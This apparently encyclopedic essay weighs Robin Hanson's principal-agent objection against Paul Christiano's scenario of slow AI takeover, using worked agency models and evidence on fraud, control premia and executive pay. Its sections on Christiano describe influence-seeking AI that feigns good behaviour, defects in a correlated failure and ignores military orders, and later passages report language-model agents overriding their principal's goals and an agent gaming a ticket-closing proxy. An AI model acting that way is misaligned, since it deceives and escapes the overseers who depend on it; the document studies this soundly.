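# The principal-agent objection to slow AI proxy failure

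## A slow AI catastrophe and an economist's objection to it

The principal-agent objection concerns whether people could gradually lose control of the world to artificial intelligence. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described such a loss of control in 2019. Later that year the economist Robin Hanson replied that Christiano was describing a problem of delegation, and that economists have studied delegation for decades without finding losses on anything like that scale. The dispute depends on what economists know about delegation and how closely AI systems resemble the people and firms that economists had in mind.

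### Principals, agents and what delegation costs

A patient who sees a doctor about chest pain wants to get well, but the doctor also cares about other things, such as his time and income. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, used this as a leading example of a principal-agent relationship. The patient is the *principal*, who delegates a task, and the doctor is the *agent*, who carries it out. She goes to him because he knows more than she does, and for the same reason she cannot check how diligent he is. Economists call this *hidden action*, meaning that the agent does something the principal cannot observe and so cannot reward or punish directly. The patient also cannot work out how careful the doctor was from how well she feels, because her recovery depends partly on chance. Arrow also described a problem of hidden information, in which the patient sees what the doctor prescribes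 but cannot tell whether it was the right drug.

None of this would hurt the patient if she and the doctor wanted exactly the same thing. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) make the same point about systems in which one AI model assigns subtasks to others. Private information is harmless while the models' incentives agree, but when they diverge it produces "agency loss", a gap between the outcome the principal intended and the actual outcome.

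*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the classic account of these costs. It adds up what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct ("bonding"), and the "residual loss" from decisions that still go against the principal's interest. For the patient, a second opinion is monitoring, and the residual loss is how much worse the treatment still is than it could have been. Jensen and Meckling thought the problem exists in every organisation and every cooperative effort.

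Some of the cost may also be an *agency rent*, the amount the agent gets above the least he would accept for doing the job. Suppose the doctor would treat the patient carefully for $200 if she could watch him work. She can't, so she pays him $250, which makes him careful because he doesn't want to lose her as a patient. The extra $50 is a rent. The doctor gains that $50, whereas careless treatment may harm the patient a lot and benefit him little. *Agency cost* is the broader term, and covers everything the principal loses through rents, monitoring and worse work, compared with having an agent who shares her aims and hides nothing.

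Principals often cannot pay for what they want because nobody can measure it, so they pay for a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. A clinic might reward its doctors for patient-satisfaction scores, and some doctors might then find it easier to agree with patients than to give them correct advice. In practice, as Arrow conceded, doctors' fees bear no relation to outcomes, and professional ethics and reputation provide much of the motivation that the theory attributes to payment.

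### Christiano's scenario

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes what might happen if developers fail at intent alignment, which means failing to build AI systems that try to do what people want. Christiano wanted to replace the familiar picture of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone else. In the discussion below the post, however, he wrote that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

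Part I of the scenario is about proxies. An AI system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it soon becomes clear which messages work. It can't learn as easily how to help Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick test gives the answer. People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than ones that are hard to measure, and Christiano expected machine learning to widen that gap because it can search through far more strategies than people can.

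Christiano's examples include companies and police forces. Profit is a proxy for the value a company delivers to its customers, but he wrote that maximising it eventually mostly means manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces would likewise reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. In both cases, the measure keeps improving after the thing it was meant to track has begun to get worse.

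For a while people notice the problems and respond with better proxies and ad hoc restrictions. But the system grows too complex for people to repair by reasoning about it, so they also hand the repairs to trial-and-error processes that pursue some easily measured objective. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

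Part II introduces influence-seeking systems, which behave well because good behaviour brings them more control over later events. Training keeps whatever performs well, so it can keep these systems too. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce them, but he worried because a wide variety of goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. He took some comfort in the fact that training proceeds by small modifications, so a system might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Once influence-seeking systems exist, they are hard to weed out. If overseers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence, and overseers can suppress these systems only if they can out-think them.

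At first, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful, though a few may fail conspicuously, as when an automated company takes the money and runs. The decisive change comes when people could no longer recover from a correlated failure, in which many AI systems fail at the same time for the same reason. From then on, the systems have more to gain from what they would control after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano expected the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few automated systems go wrong and the shock spreads to others. He also allowed for a quieter ending in which military leaders issue an order and it is ignored. He explained in the discussion that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by "influence".

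### Hanson's argument

Hanson, who teaches economics at George Mason University, had argued years earlier with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about a much faster scenario, in which a small AI improves itself and takes over the world in a weekend. His answer then was that innovation has mostly been small, incremental and spread across many industries. Christiano's scenario needs no such leap, so Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, turned to a different part of economics. He set aside the older worry that AI systems might earn and save until they owned most capital, which he did not take to be Christiano's. What remained, as he saw it, was a claim about agency, and his case against it can be put in five steps:

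1. Christiano's scenario is an agency problem. People give tasks to AI systems whose knowledge and actions they cannot fully see, and suffer from what the systems take or fail to deliver.
2. Agency rents and losses plausibly scale with the value of the activity. When an activity yields twice as much, the principal loses about twice as much to agency problems.
3. Economists have not found that smarter agents are more troublesome, all else equal.
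4. Economists' models typically contain perfectly rational agents already, and these models typically yield limited and modest rents and losses.
5. Anyone who thinks that AI agents are radically different therefore has to supply the argument.

Christiano's own wording makes it easy to read his scenario as a principal-agent problem. He wrote that over the short term the forces taking control from humans would not look so different from principal-agent problems in human institutions. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) thought Hanson's reading reasonable given the original wording, although Christiano told them that his scenario does not need unusually large rents. Christiano's earlier reply had not satisfied Hanson, who recalled in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, being "kind of baffled" to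 hear that the post had not been about an agency problem.

Hanson's objection depends on the claim that agency losses grow in proportion to the value of delegation. Suppose delegating to AI systems is worth 100 to a principal and she loses 10 of it to agency costs, so she keeps 90. If the systems become twice as useful and the loss keeps pace, she gets 200, loses 20 and keeps 180. More generally, if V is the value of the activity and L the loss, she keeps V − L, which grows with V as long as L remains a fixed fraction of V below one. For better AI to leave her worse off than before, the loss would have to grow by more than the value does, from 10 to over 110. For her to end up worse off than if she had never delegated, it would have to exceed 200. A catastrophe would require a still larger loss, which is why Hanson regarded the scenario as so far out of line with ordinary agency problems.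 But he offered proportional scaling only as something "easy to believe" and gave no measurements for it.

The point about rationality has a firmer basis, because Arrow confirms that in the standard theory the principal and the agent both decide optimally within their constraints. Such an agent already finds every profitable trick that its situation allows, so it makes little sense to ask what would happen if it were cleverer. Critics answer that the same assumption makes the principal just as clever, which is in doubt when the agent is an advanced AI. The words "all else equal" also leave open the possibility that a more capable agent might be harder to observe and do damage in that way.

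Hanson illustrated his view with a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He found it "far from obvious" that the child does worse on average by choosing a smarter agent, or when the whole pool of candidates becomes smarter. He found it even less obvious that the child would do worst with the smartest agents possible, and he suspected the opposite. The example is useful because its principal is plainly less capable than the agents, which is not true of most of the models. But it appeals to intuition, and Hanson cited no record of how young heirs have fared.

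### How strong the claim is

Carlier and Davidson summarised Hanson as believing that the principal-agent literature provides strong evidence against rents as high as the scenario seemed to imply. Hanson replied "I didn't say that" in the discussion under their post, and repeated his earlier sentence placing the burden of argument on those who think the AI case is radically different. He had said that a large body of work gives no support to the idea that smarter agents cause disastrous losses, not that economists have ruled out an AI catastrophe. To meet the burden he described, a critic has to name some feature of AI agents that the usual models leave out and give a reason to think that it makes losses much larger.

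Hanson counted 234,000 papers on Google Scholar with the keyword "principal-agent", and a literature that large gives the demand some force. How much depends on whether those papers dealt with the relevant cases, since economists would not have found a danger in situations they never modelled.

People sometimes combine this claim with a looser one about history. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out to Carlier and Davidson that since the industrial revolution people seem to have used more and more proxies and optimised them more and more heavily, yet things have kept getting better. This is evidence against Part I of Christiano's scenario if Part I means that people become worse off in absolute terms. The evidence doesn't depend on any model's assumptions, but it mixes the effects of delegation with everything else that has raised living standards,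 and nearly all the optimising was done by people and their organisations. The historical claim could also be false while the other is true, because even if delegation had been disastrous in the past, smarter agents would not necessarily have been to blame.

Hanson also wrote that even if agency problems with AI turned out to be unusually severe, that would not justify trying to solve them so far ahead of knowing the details. When AI Impacts interviewed him, he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and he compared early safety work to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. He said that one should usually wait until a problem appears "in a substantial form". Researchers can now study conflicts of interest in working AI agents, so by that standard the case for waiting has become much weaker, though the rest of his argument does not depend on waiting.

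### What makes delegation harder

Hanson did not think that all agency problems are mild. He listed factors that economists have found to make them harder:

- Relevant information and actions are hidden from the principal and from other agents.
- Information about outcomes is noisy, or effort and outcome are only loosely connected.
- Agents and principals are impatient and averse to risk.
- The agent is unusual, so that few others are like it.
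- The principal can threaten more extreme outcomes.
- Agents can easily coordinate with one another.

The entry about threats is puzzling, since in many models a heavier penalty makes it easier to deter an agent from shirking. The others are straightforward, and several replies to Hanson start from them. If people cannot follow what an AI system is doing, more of its conduct is hidden. If no human can do the same job, the agent is unusual in Hanson's sense. A principal who runs thousands of copies of one model also has reason to worry that they will coordinate. Critics who argue this way can accept what Hanson said about intelligence and still expect AI agents to be difficult to manage.

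## Why standard agency models give limited losses

Hanson relied on economists' models of delegation, which he said typically give limited and modest losses. In the simplest of these models, a principal hires an agent and decides in advance what she will pay for each result. She sees how the job turns out but not how hard the agent worked. Her losses are limited partly by the math of the model and partly by assumptions economists build into it.

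### A salesman whose effort nobody sees

Suppose the owner of a firm sends a salesman to win an order worth 100 to her. He wins it with probability 0.8 if he prepares carefully and 0.5 if he doesn't. He would want 6 to prepare because it is tedious. He has no other work, so he accepts any job that leaves him no worse off than not working. He also has no savings, so the owner cannot fine him if he loses the order. Economists call this *limited liability*, which means that nobody can make the agent pay more than it has.

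If the owner could watch him prepare, she would pay him 6 for doing it and nothing otherwise. She would then expect 0.8 × 100 − 6 = 74, the most she could get from the arrangement.

In fact she sees only whether the order comes in, so she offers a bonus, b, for winning it and nothing for losing it. Write c for the cost of preparing, and pH and pL for the chances of winning with and without preparation. The salesman prepares if he expects at least as much from preparing as from not bothering:

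pH × b − c ≥ pL × b

The smallest bonus that satisfies this is b = c / (pH − pL), which here is 6 / 0.3 = 20. If he prepares, he wins eight times in ten, so he expects 16. Subtracting the 6 that preparing costs him leaves him 10 better off than at home, and this 10 is his agency rent. In general the rent is pL × c / (pH − pL), which is what he would expect to collect by turning up unprepared. The owner has to leave him that much or he won't prepare. She keeps 80 − 16 = 64 of the possible 74.

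Now suppose the order is easier to win, and an unprepared salesman gets it with probability 0.7. Winning is now poor evidence that he prepared, so the bonus would have to be 6 / 0.1 = 60 to make him prepare. The owner would expect to pay out 48 and keep 32. She does much better by offering no bonus and letting him go unprepared, which gives her an expected 70. Her loss is only 4, although the incentive problem is far worse, because she can accept unprepared work. The salesman gets no rent this time, so the whole loss comes from worse work.

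| Chance of winning unprepared | Bonus needed | Owner keeps if she pays it | Owner keeps with no bonus | Her loss against 74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 72 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 64 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 56 | 60 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 32 | 70 | 4 |

If V is the value of the order, preparation adds (pH − pL) × V − c. The owner loses the smaller of that amount and the rent, because she stops paying for preparation once the rent exceeds what preparation adds. In this example her loss peaks at about 16, a little over a fifth of the 74, when an unprepared salesman wins the order about 58% of the time.

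The proportional scaling that Hanson supposed in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* holds in this model only if the cost of preparing, c, grows too. If the order is worth 200 and nothing else changes, the bonus is still 20 and the rent still 10, so the loss does not grow. If c doubles too, the loss doubles. For the loss to grow faster than the value of the order, either c has to grow faster than that value or the results have to become worse evidence of effort.

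Here c can stand for anything the agent gives up by doing the job properly, such as a bribe from a rival firm to turn up unprepared. If c rose to 12 while the order stayed at 100, the owner would stop paying for preparation and lose 18 out of a possible 68. So an agent does become more expensive to employ when its opportunities on the side grow faster than the value of its work.

### Where the rent comes from

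Carlier and Davidson originally wrote that agency theory confirms that agents will get some rents. Commenting on their post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why, since agents competing for work should bid against each other until no rent remains. He cited a model from a lecture where the agent earns no rent even though interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect. Carlier and Davidson agreed that their sentence was wrong and changed "will" to "could", but they still thought that only something close to perfect competition between agents would eliminate rents.

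In the salesman example, competition does not remove the rent. The owner already has all the bargaining power, since she makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the salesman still gets a rent of 10. Suppose a second, identical salesman offers to work for a bonus of 15. She should turn him down because he wouldn't prepare: preparing would raise his expected bonus by 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 but cost him 6. A larger pool of applicants helps her only if it contains someone who minds preparing less. If preparing costs a salesman 3, he needs a bonus of 10 and gets a rent of 5.

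The rent disappears once the owner can punish. Suppose she pays him 10 if he wins the order and fines him 10 if he loses it. He is still 20 better off winning than losing, so he prepares, but his expected pay is now 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, which equals his cost of preparing. She keeps the full 74. If he had savings of only 4, she could fine him only 4, and his rent would be 6. The rent therefore requires both hidden action and a limit on punishment.

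The owner could also sell him the job. He would pay her 74 in advance and keep the whole 100 if the order came in, and he would prepare because the entire gain was his. This works only if the salesman has 74 to spend. With an AI system, it would make the system the owner of the business it runs, which comes close to the transfer of control that worries Christiano.

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) describes a job whose result equals the agent's effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If the agent makes the agreed effort, the result can't be lower than that effort, so a lower result proves that he shirked. A heavy enough penalty for such results makes him work, so he never incurs it.

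An agent who can pay fines still costs the principal something if he dislikes risk. A salesman who may lose 10 through bad luck wants compensation for that risk. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2016), in *Moral Hazard*, list this conflict between incentives and risk-sharing alongside the one between incentives and rents. A common approximation puts the extra cost at r × c² × pH(1 − pH) / 2(pH − pL)², where r measures how much the agent dislikes risk. With r at 0.05, the salesman would cost the owner an additional 1.6. The cost rises steeply as pL approaches pH. Hanson listed both noisy results and risk-averse agents as aggravating factors.

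Holmstrom assumed a risk-averse agent, because the problem can otherwise be avoided, and proved that with such an agent hidden effort always causes some loss. In his numerical example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. When nobody can see his effort, he puts in half as much, and a weighted sum of the two parties' welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16. This loss of a quarter is substantial but not catastrophic. A risk-neutral AI agent would spare its principal this loss.

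### What keeps the loss within bounds

The owner starts with several advantages. She knows every way the salesman might do the job and the odds that go with each, and she needed those odds to work out that the bonus should be 20. If he had an option she hadn't thought of, the bonus might reward it. She also writes the contract. If he made the offer instead, he could ask for nearly everything his work adds, but no more, because she can refuse. Both can also rely on courts to enforce what they agreed.

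With two levels of effort and a failure that costs nothing, the owner keeps at least half of what she would get if she could watch the salesman, whatever the values of c, pH and pL. This no longer holds if failure does harm. Suppose a botched visit costs her 350 in lost customers. A prepared salesman then brings her 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 350 = 10 on average, before his pay. If she could watch him, she would pay him 6 and gain 4. Since she can't, she would have to pay him 16 on average, so she doesn't send him and loses the whole gain of 4. Sending him unprepared would have cost her 125 on average, so her loss is limited to 4 only because she is free not to send him.

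A commenter under Hanson's post, apparently the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah, raised this as an objection. He thought it at least conceivable that an AI system could make people worse off, but the standard model rules that out. It assumes a rational principal, who always does at least as well as she would by giving the agent no control.

The objection is right that the model assumes the floor under the principal's payoff. It is less damaging to Hanson's point about the size of the loss, because the owner's loss of only 10 out of 74 follows from c and the two probabilities, and other values give larger or smaller losses. But a catastrophe would put people below the floor, far worse off than if they had never delegated. No choice of numbers can produce that result while the principal knows the odds and can refuse, so its absence from these models is weak evidence that it won't happen.

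The floor is also only a comparison between two choices open to the owner on the same day, and both may be worse than what she had before her competitors hired better salesmen.

The same commenter guessed that economists take norms, laws and institutions for granted. Hanson replied that these models usually leave norms and laws out. Another reader pointed out that both statements could be true, since a model with no variable for the law may still be accurate only where the law works. For example, the fine of 10 is just a number in the model, but in practice somebody has to collect it.

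In Jensen and Meckling's model, the share price also protects the principal. Suppose the owner of a firm sells shares in it and stays on as manager. Investors expect him to spend some of the firm's money on himself, so they pay less for the shares. If they expect him to waste 10 in a firm otherwise worth 100, they value it at 90, and the manager bears the cost of his own future waste. He then has a reason to offer audits or other guarantees. But investors can lower the price only for waste they foresee.

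### Agents that nobody pays

Developers do not pay AI systems a bonus for each success, so it is not obvious that these models apply to AI. Carlier and Davidson thought the difference would matter little. They expected AI systems to work for people by default, but suggested replacing the wage in the model with another resource a system could use, such as computing power. The agency rent is then extra computing power that the system can use for its own purposes. They acknowledged that the idea needs clarifying, since an operator may switch a system off after each run, leaving it little chance to save anything.

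Others reject the analogy altogether. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) states that an artificial agent "has no interests of its own". It does not want leisure or a larger empire, as a human manager might, so incentive pay "has no purchase" on it. Losses still arise, because principals leave things out of their instructions and cannot see everything the agent reads or does. An agent told to resolve customers' tickets quickly may close them unresolved. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) similarly argues that an AI agent has no inherent values, and that conflict arises because nobody can specify its objective completely.

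In the salesman model, an agent without interests has c = 0. It needs no bonus and earns no rent, so the predicted loss is zero. But the agent that closes unresolved tickets does cause a loss, and the model has no term for it. If Darapaneni and LaCroix are right about AI agents, the modest rents in economists' models are weak evidence of the losses such agents would cause, and Hanson cannot rely on them.

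They may not be right. Developers write the training objective, but the trained system may pursue something else. Christiano's influence-seeking systems would sometimes give up a chance of more control by doing exactly what people asked, so for them c is greater than zero. Models built on pay therefore seem to fit Part II of his scenario better than Part I, where the trouble comes from proxies.

One reader of Carlier and Davidson's post proposed treating the "contract" as a metaphor for how people set an AI system's motivations, with reward during training replacing the salesman's bonus. Developers can give this reward at almost no cost, so the rent of 10 would no longer cost the principal anything. They can also make the reward negative, so the limit on fines would not apply. The principal would still have to work out which behaviour to reward, and she would have no guarantee that the trained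 system cares about reward once training ends.

Economists no longer think of incentives only as pay. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016), who wrote the 1979 paper, described his move from studying pay for performance to studying firms that rely heavily on nonfinancial instruments, partly because employees have several tasks. In models of "optimal delegation", the principal pays nothing extra and instead restricts what the agent may do, as when a head office lets a branch manager spend up to a fixed limit. Carlier and Davidson likened this to confining an AI system but did not expect the models to help much, because economists assume that the restriction works.

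In some cases, the principal's only decision is whether to delegate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2025) analyses that choice for a principal who is uncertain about an AI system. She has to weigh how far its values differ from hers against how accurate its beliefs are and which acts are available to it. An imperfectly aligned system may be worth using if it knows much more than she does. But she has to rely on her own estimates, and if those are badly wrong, delegating can leave her worse off than refusing would have.

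Darapaneni and colleagues offer a model without pay in which the principal decides how many of an agent's actions to review. If a is the share that nobody reviews, m the cost of one review and h the expected harm from an unreviewed action, the expected cost per action is

T(a) = m(1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

where β reflects how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. Take a review cost of 10 and β of 1.5. When h is 3, the principal does best to leave 78% of actions unreviewed, at a cost of about 7.3 per action. When h is 8, she leaves only 8% unreviewed and the cost is about 9.9. Once h reaches 10 she reviews everything and pays 10.

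The principal would still lose 10 if an unreviewed action did a million in harm, because in the model review prevents the harm and she can review every action. So losses can have a ceiling even without any pay, and here too the ceiling comes from an option the modellers gave her. Darapaneni and colleagues call the model conceptual and say nobody has estimated its parameters.

### How sensitive the results are

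Carlier and Davidson warned that principal-agent models are brittle, meaning that their conclusions can depend very sensitively on the assumptions. According to a textbook they quoted, economists have found very few general results about the form of the best contract. Holmstrom had noticed this in his own model, where he could easily construct cases in which the best pay schedule is a straight line or even has two peaks.

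Some of the results are strange. Suppose a job can have a bad, middling or good outcome. An agent who works hard gets each outcome a third of the time, while an idle one gets the middling outcome two thirds of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. A bad outcome is then as strong a sign of hard work as a good one. If the agent dislikes risk, the best contract pays him the same for both and less for the middling outcome.

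Carlier and Davidson concluded that nobody should expect a general answer to how large AI agency rents will be. Hanson replied that there are thousands of critiques of this kind, and that people could make the same complaint about any theory in any field. Another reader answered that physics is good enough to send a probe to a distant planet, whereas getting practical results from economics is largely guesswork. Carlier and Davidson said they were not dismissing economic theory, and that new models might well help estimate the rents of AI agents.

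Hanson has the stronger argument about the size of losses, because the textbook's remark is about the form of contracts. In the salesman example, the best contract changes from a bonus of 20 to no bonus when pL rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but the owner never loses more than 16, whatever the value of pL. This limit remains when the numbers change, but it might not if the owner didn't know the odds or had no right to refuse.

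His claim about smarter agents is easier to challenge. The model has no parameter for intelligence, so the effect of a smarter agent depends on which number we change. In the original example the owner kept 64. If a smarter salesman finds preparing half as tedious, she keeps 72. If he instead wins 60% of the time unprepared, but no more often than before when he prepares, she keeps 60. If his talents attract bribes that raise c to 12, she keeps 50. We can't tell from Hanson's phrase "all else equal" which of these cases a smarter AI agent would resemble.

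## What delegation has cost in practice

The losses in the salesman example came from invented numbers, but economists have also tried to measure what real principals lose. Agents hide what they take, so most estimates are indirect. Much of the evidence concerns shareholders, who entrust their money to a company's managers or to whoever controls the company.

### Fraud in companies

Courts, auditors, regulators and the financial press help protect shareholders in large American companies. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud happens anyway, which is difficult because the records contain only detected fraud.

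They got around this by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited the energy company Enron until its accounting scandal broke in late 2001. About a fifth of large public companies were Andersen clients and had to find new auditors, while journalists and short-sellers searched them for the next scandal. Suppose fraud had been equally common at Andersen's clients and at other firms, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former clients. If 3% of those clients were then found to have committed fraud, against 1% of other firms, normal scrutiny would be catching one fraud in three.

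Dyck and his coauthors found that about a third of frauds are detected, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. Between 1998 and early 2005, about 3.4% of large firms in an average year were committing a securities fraud that was later detected. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives an estimate of about 10% of large firms committing fraud in any year.

To estimate the cost, they took two figures from earlier research. A firm loses about 25% of its share value when its fraud is discovered, and about 11% when it isn't. The average, weighted by the proportion of frauds discovered, is 16%. With one firm in ten committing fraud, the cost is 1.6% of the value of all shares each year, or $830 billion in 2021. If shares would otherwise return 8% a year, fraud takes a fifth of that return.

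Almost all of the 25% is lost reputation rather than agency rent, as investors, suppliers and customers change the terms on which they deal with the firm. Managers who own few shares may commit a fraud that costs the company far more than it brings them. Covering it up can also be expensive. The Japanese company Olympus hid a loss of $730 million for two decades, partly by making bad acquisitions that cost another $300 million.

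The total harm is probably greater than the 1.6%, which leaves out lawful waste, such as an extravagant headquarters, and what lenders, employees and competitors lose. The figure is also too low if the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, because more than 10% of firms would then be committing them. On the other hand, these are alleged frauds, because the companies settled before any court reached a verdict.

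*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), estimates that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud each year. This is the examiners' own estimate, not a figure calculated from the survey's cases. The 2,402 cases had a median loss of $104,000. Each respondent described the largest case they had investigated since January 2024, so the sample overstates the size of the typical fraud and excludes fraud that went undetected. ACFE also applies the 5% to the world's annual output to get a loss of more than $5.5 trillion, although output is not the same as revenue.

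Frauds by three or more people had a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for frauds by one person. This fits Hanson's remark that agents are harder to manage when they can coordinate, although large frauds may just need more people.

### What control of a company is worth

Some agents take a lot without breaking any law a court could enforce. A shareholder who controls a company might have it sell its products cheaply to another business he owns. Outside shareholders would lose money but struggle to prove that the price was unfair.

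*Private Benefits of Control* (Dyck and Zingales, 2002) estimates the value of such opportunities from what buyers pay for control. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and an investor buys a controlling block of 40 at $13.50 each. Once the sale is public, the other shares trade at $10. All the shares carry the same dividends, so the extra $140 paid for the block must be what the buyer expects to gain from control, or 14% of the company's $1,000 value.

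Dyck and Zingales also found an average of 14%, across 412 sales in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000. Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control* reports the same average from a later count of 393 sales. The country averages ranged from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil. The value of control can be negative because control also has drawbacks, such as having to keep much of one's wealth in a single firm.

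The figures for single countries are much less certain than the average. The economist Nenova compared the prices of shares with different voting rights and estimated the value of control at 23% in both Brazil and Australia. Dyck and Zingales estimated it at 65% in Brazil and 2% in Australia.

Control of a company was worth less in countries where the law protected small shareholders and the authorities enforced it. It was also worth less where more people read newspapers, firms paid the taxes they owed, and competition was stronger. When Dyck and Zingales tested these factors together, newspaper readership and tax compliance seemed to matter most. They suggested that tax inspectors incidentally help shareholders, since both want to know what a company really earned. But these conditions tend to occur together, and 39 countries are too few to separate their effects reliably.

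The 14% measures what the person in control gains, which may be more or less than the other shareholders lose. An executive who pursues an opportunity that the company didn't want may cost them nothing. Another may destroy two dollars of value to gain one. *The Determinants of the Block Premium and of Private Benefits of Control* (Albuquerque and Schroth, 2009) found large private benefits and associated losses that benefit nobody, but also that controlling shareholders create value.

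### Whether losses grow with the stakes

Hanson's argument also relies on losses growing no faster than the value of what people delegate. Economists have a long record of one relevant quantity, the pay of chief executives at firms of different sizes.

Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, proposed that pay depends on the size of the executive's own firm and on the size of a typical large firm:

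pay ∝ (own firm's size)^(1/3) × (typical firm's size)^(2/3)

If one firm grows eightfold while the others stay the same, its chief executive's pay only doubles, so pay as a share of the firm's value falls to a quarter of what it was. That share doesn't change when all large firms grow eightfold, because pay then rises eightfold too. A slightly better executive is worth more to a larger firm, so firms that are all growing bid up pay as they compete for talent. Between 1980 and 2003, the market value of large American companies and the pay of their chief executives both rose about sixfold.

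In this model, pay is the price of talent and contains no rent. Replacing the 250th best chief executive with the best would raise a firm's value by only 0.016%, yet the best earns more than six times as much. Other economists attribute the rise in pay to executives who exploit weak boards. Gabaix and Landier replied that, taken literally, this would mean the average chief executive steals about 80% of his pay, which they found implausible.

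If they are right, the record shows how the price of talent grows but little about how rents grow. It does suggest that shareholders could not have lost much through chief executives' pay, even if all of it had been rent, because that pay came to about 0.5% of earnings at the 500 largest firms between 1992 and 2003.

The relationship between pay and firm size also looks much weaker over a longer period. Frydman and Saks (2010), in *Executive Compensation*, collected the pay of the three best-paid officers at 101 large American firms from 1936 to 2005. Median pay hardly changed in real terms from the late 1940s to the mid-1970s, although firms grew considerably. The table shows the percentage increase in pay when the average firm in their sample grew by 1%. A value of 1 would mean that pay rose in proportion to firm size.

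| Measure of firm size | Period | Simple estimate | Allowing for a time trend | Using yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | 1946–1975 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Market value | 1976–2005 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Sales | 1946–1975 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Sales | 1976–2005 | 2.65 | −0.31 | 0.17 |

The estimate of 0.94 agrees with Gabaix and Landier. But Frydman and Saks warned that pay and firm size may both have been rising for other reasons, and the estimate drops to 0.21 when they compare year-to-year changes. The estimate of 2.65 means that pay grew much faster than the business, which would count against Hanson's argument if pay were a rent. But it turns negative once they allow for a time trend, so it is weak evidence. Their data also fit poorly with the theory of weak boards, because boards do not seem to have been stricter in the decades when pay was flat.

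In *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat later checked the theory against the financial crisis. Firm value fell by 17% between 2007 and 2009 and pay fell by 28%. Over the next two years, firm value rose by 19% and pay rose by 22%. This makes it less likely that the two merely shared an upward trend in recent decades, but it doesn't explain why pay was flat in the 1950s and 1960s.

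ACFE's fraud cases allow another rough comparison. The median loss per case ranged only from $100,000 to $126,000 across organisations of different sizes, and was highest at those with fewer than 100 employees. Larger organisations presumably have more cases, so their total losses may still grow in proportion to their size. The median loss varied more with the offender's position, from $50,000 for ordinary employees to $475,000 for owners and executives, which suggests that losses depend on how much authority the agent has.

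Hanson's proportional rule is therefore a reasonable guess with little direct support. His argument would still hold if losses grew more slowly than the stakes, and these records contain no robust evidence that losses grow faster. But the executives of 2003 were similar to those of 1980 and managed larger firms, so the records don't show how losses change when agents become more capable, which is also part of the dispute about AI.

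### Where oversight is weak

Public spending in poor countries has produced some much larger losses. Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson (2004), in *Local Capture*, compared the grants that Uganda's central government sent out for primary schools with what the schools received. Between 1991 and 1995, schools received only 13% of the grant money on average, and most received nothing. Local officials and politicians captured most of the money. The 13% figure covers only this grant, which was for expenses other than wages, not Uganda's whole education budget.

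The share of transfers that reached schools rose sharply after the government began publishing them in newspapers, where parents and head teachers could see how much their school was due. Other reforms took place in the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from publicity.

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Benjamin Olken (2007) isolated the effect of audits by assigning them at random among more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated what the materials and labour should have cost. Olken counted the difference between these estimates and the villages' reported spending as missing.

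Villages normally faced about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken had officials tell some villages in advance that an audit was certain, and this reduced the share of money that went missing by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28%. Inviting more villagers to meetings where officials accounted for the money made little difference on average.

About a fifth of the money still went missing when everyone knew auditors were coming. Audits reveal some kinds of misconduct better than others, and villages expecting an audit gave more of the work to relatives of the officials in charge. In terms of the salesman model, the audits made the hidden action easier to see, but the agents still had other ways to benefit.

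### Language models as agents

*Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) describes an early test in which AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acted for a principal in a simple online shopping task, while the researchers varied who knew what. Agents based on both models overrode the principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 adapted its behaviour to the change in information, while the newer GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to the values from its earlier training.

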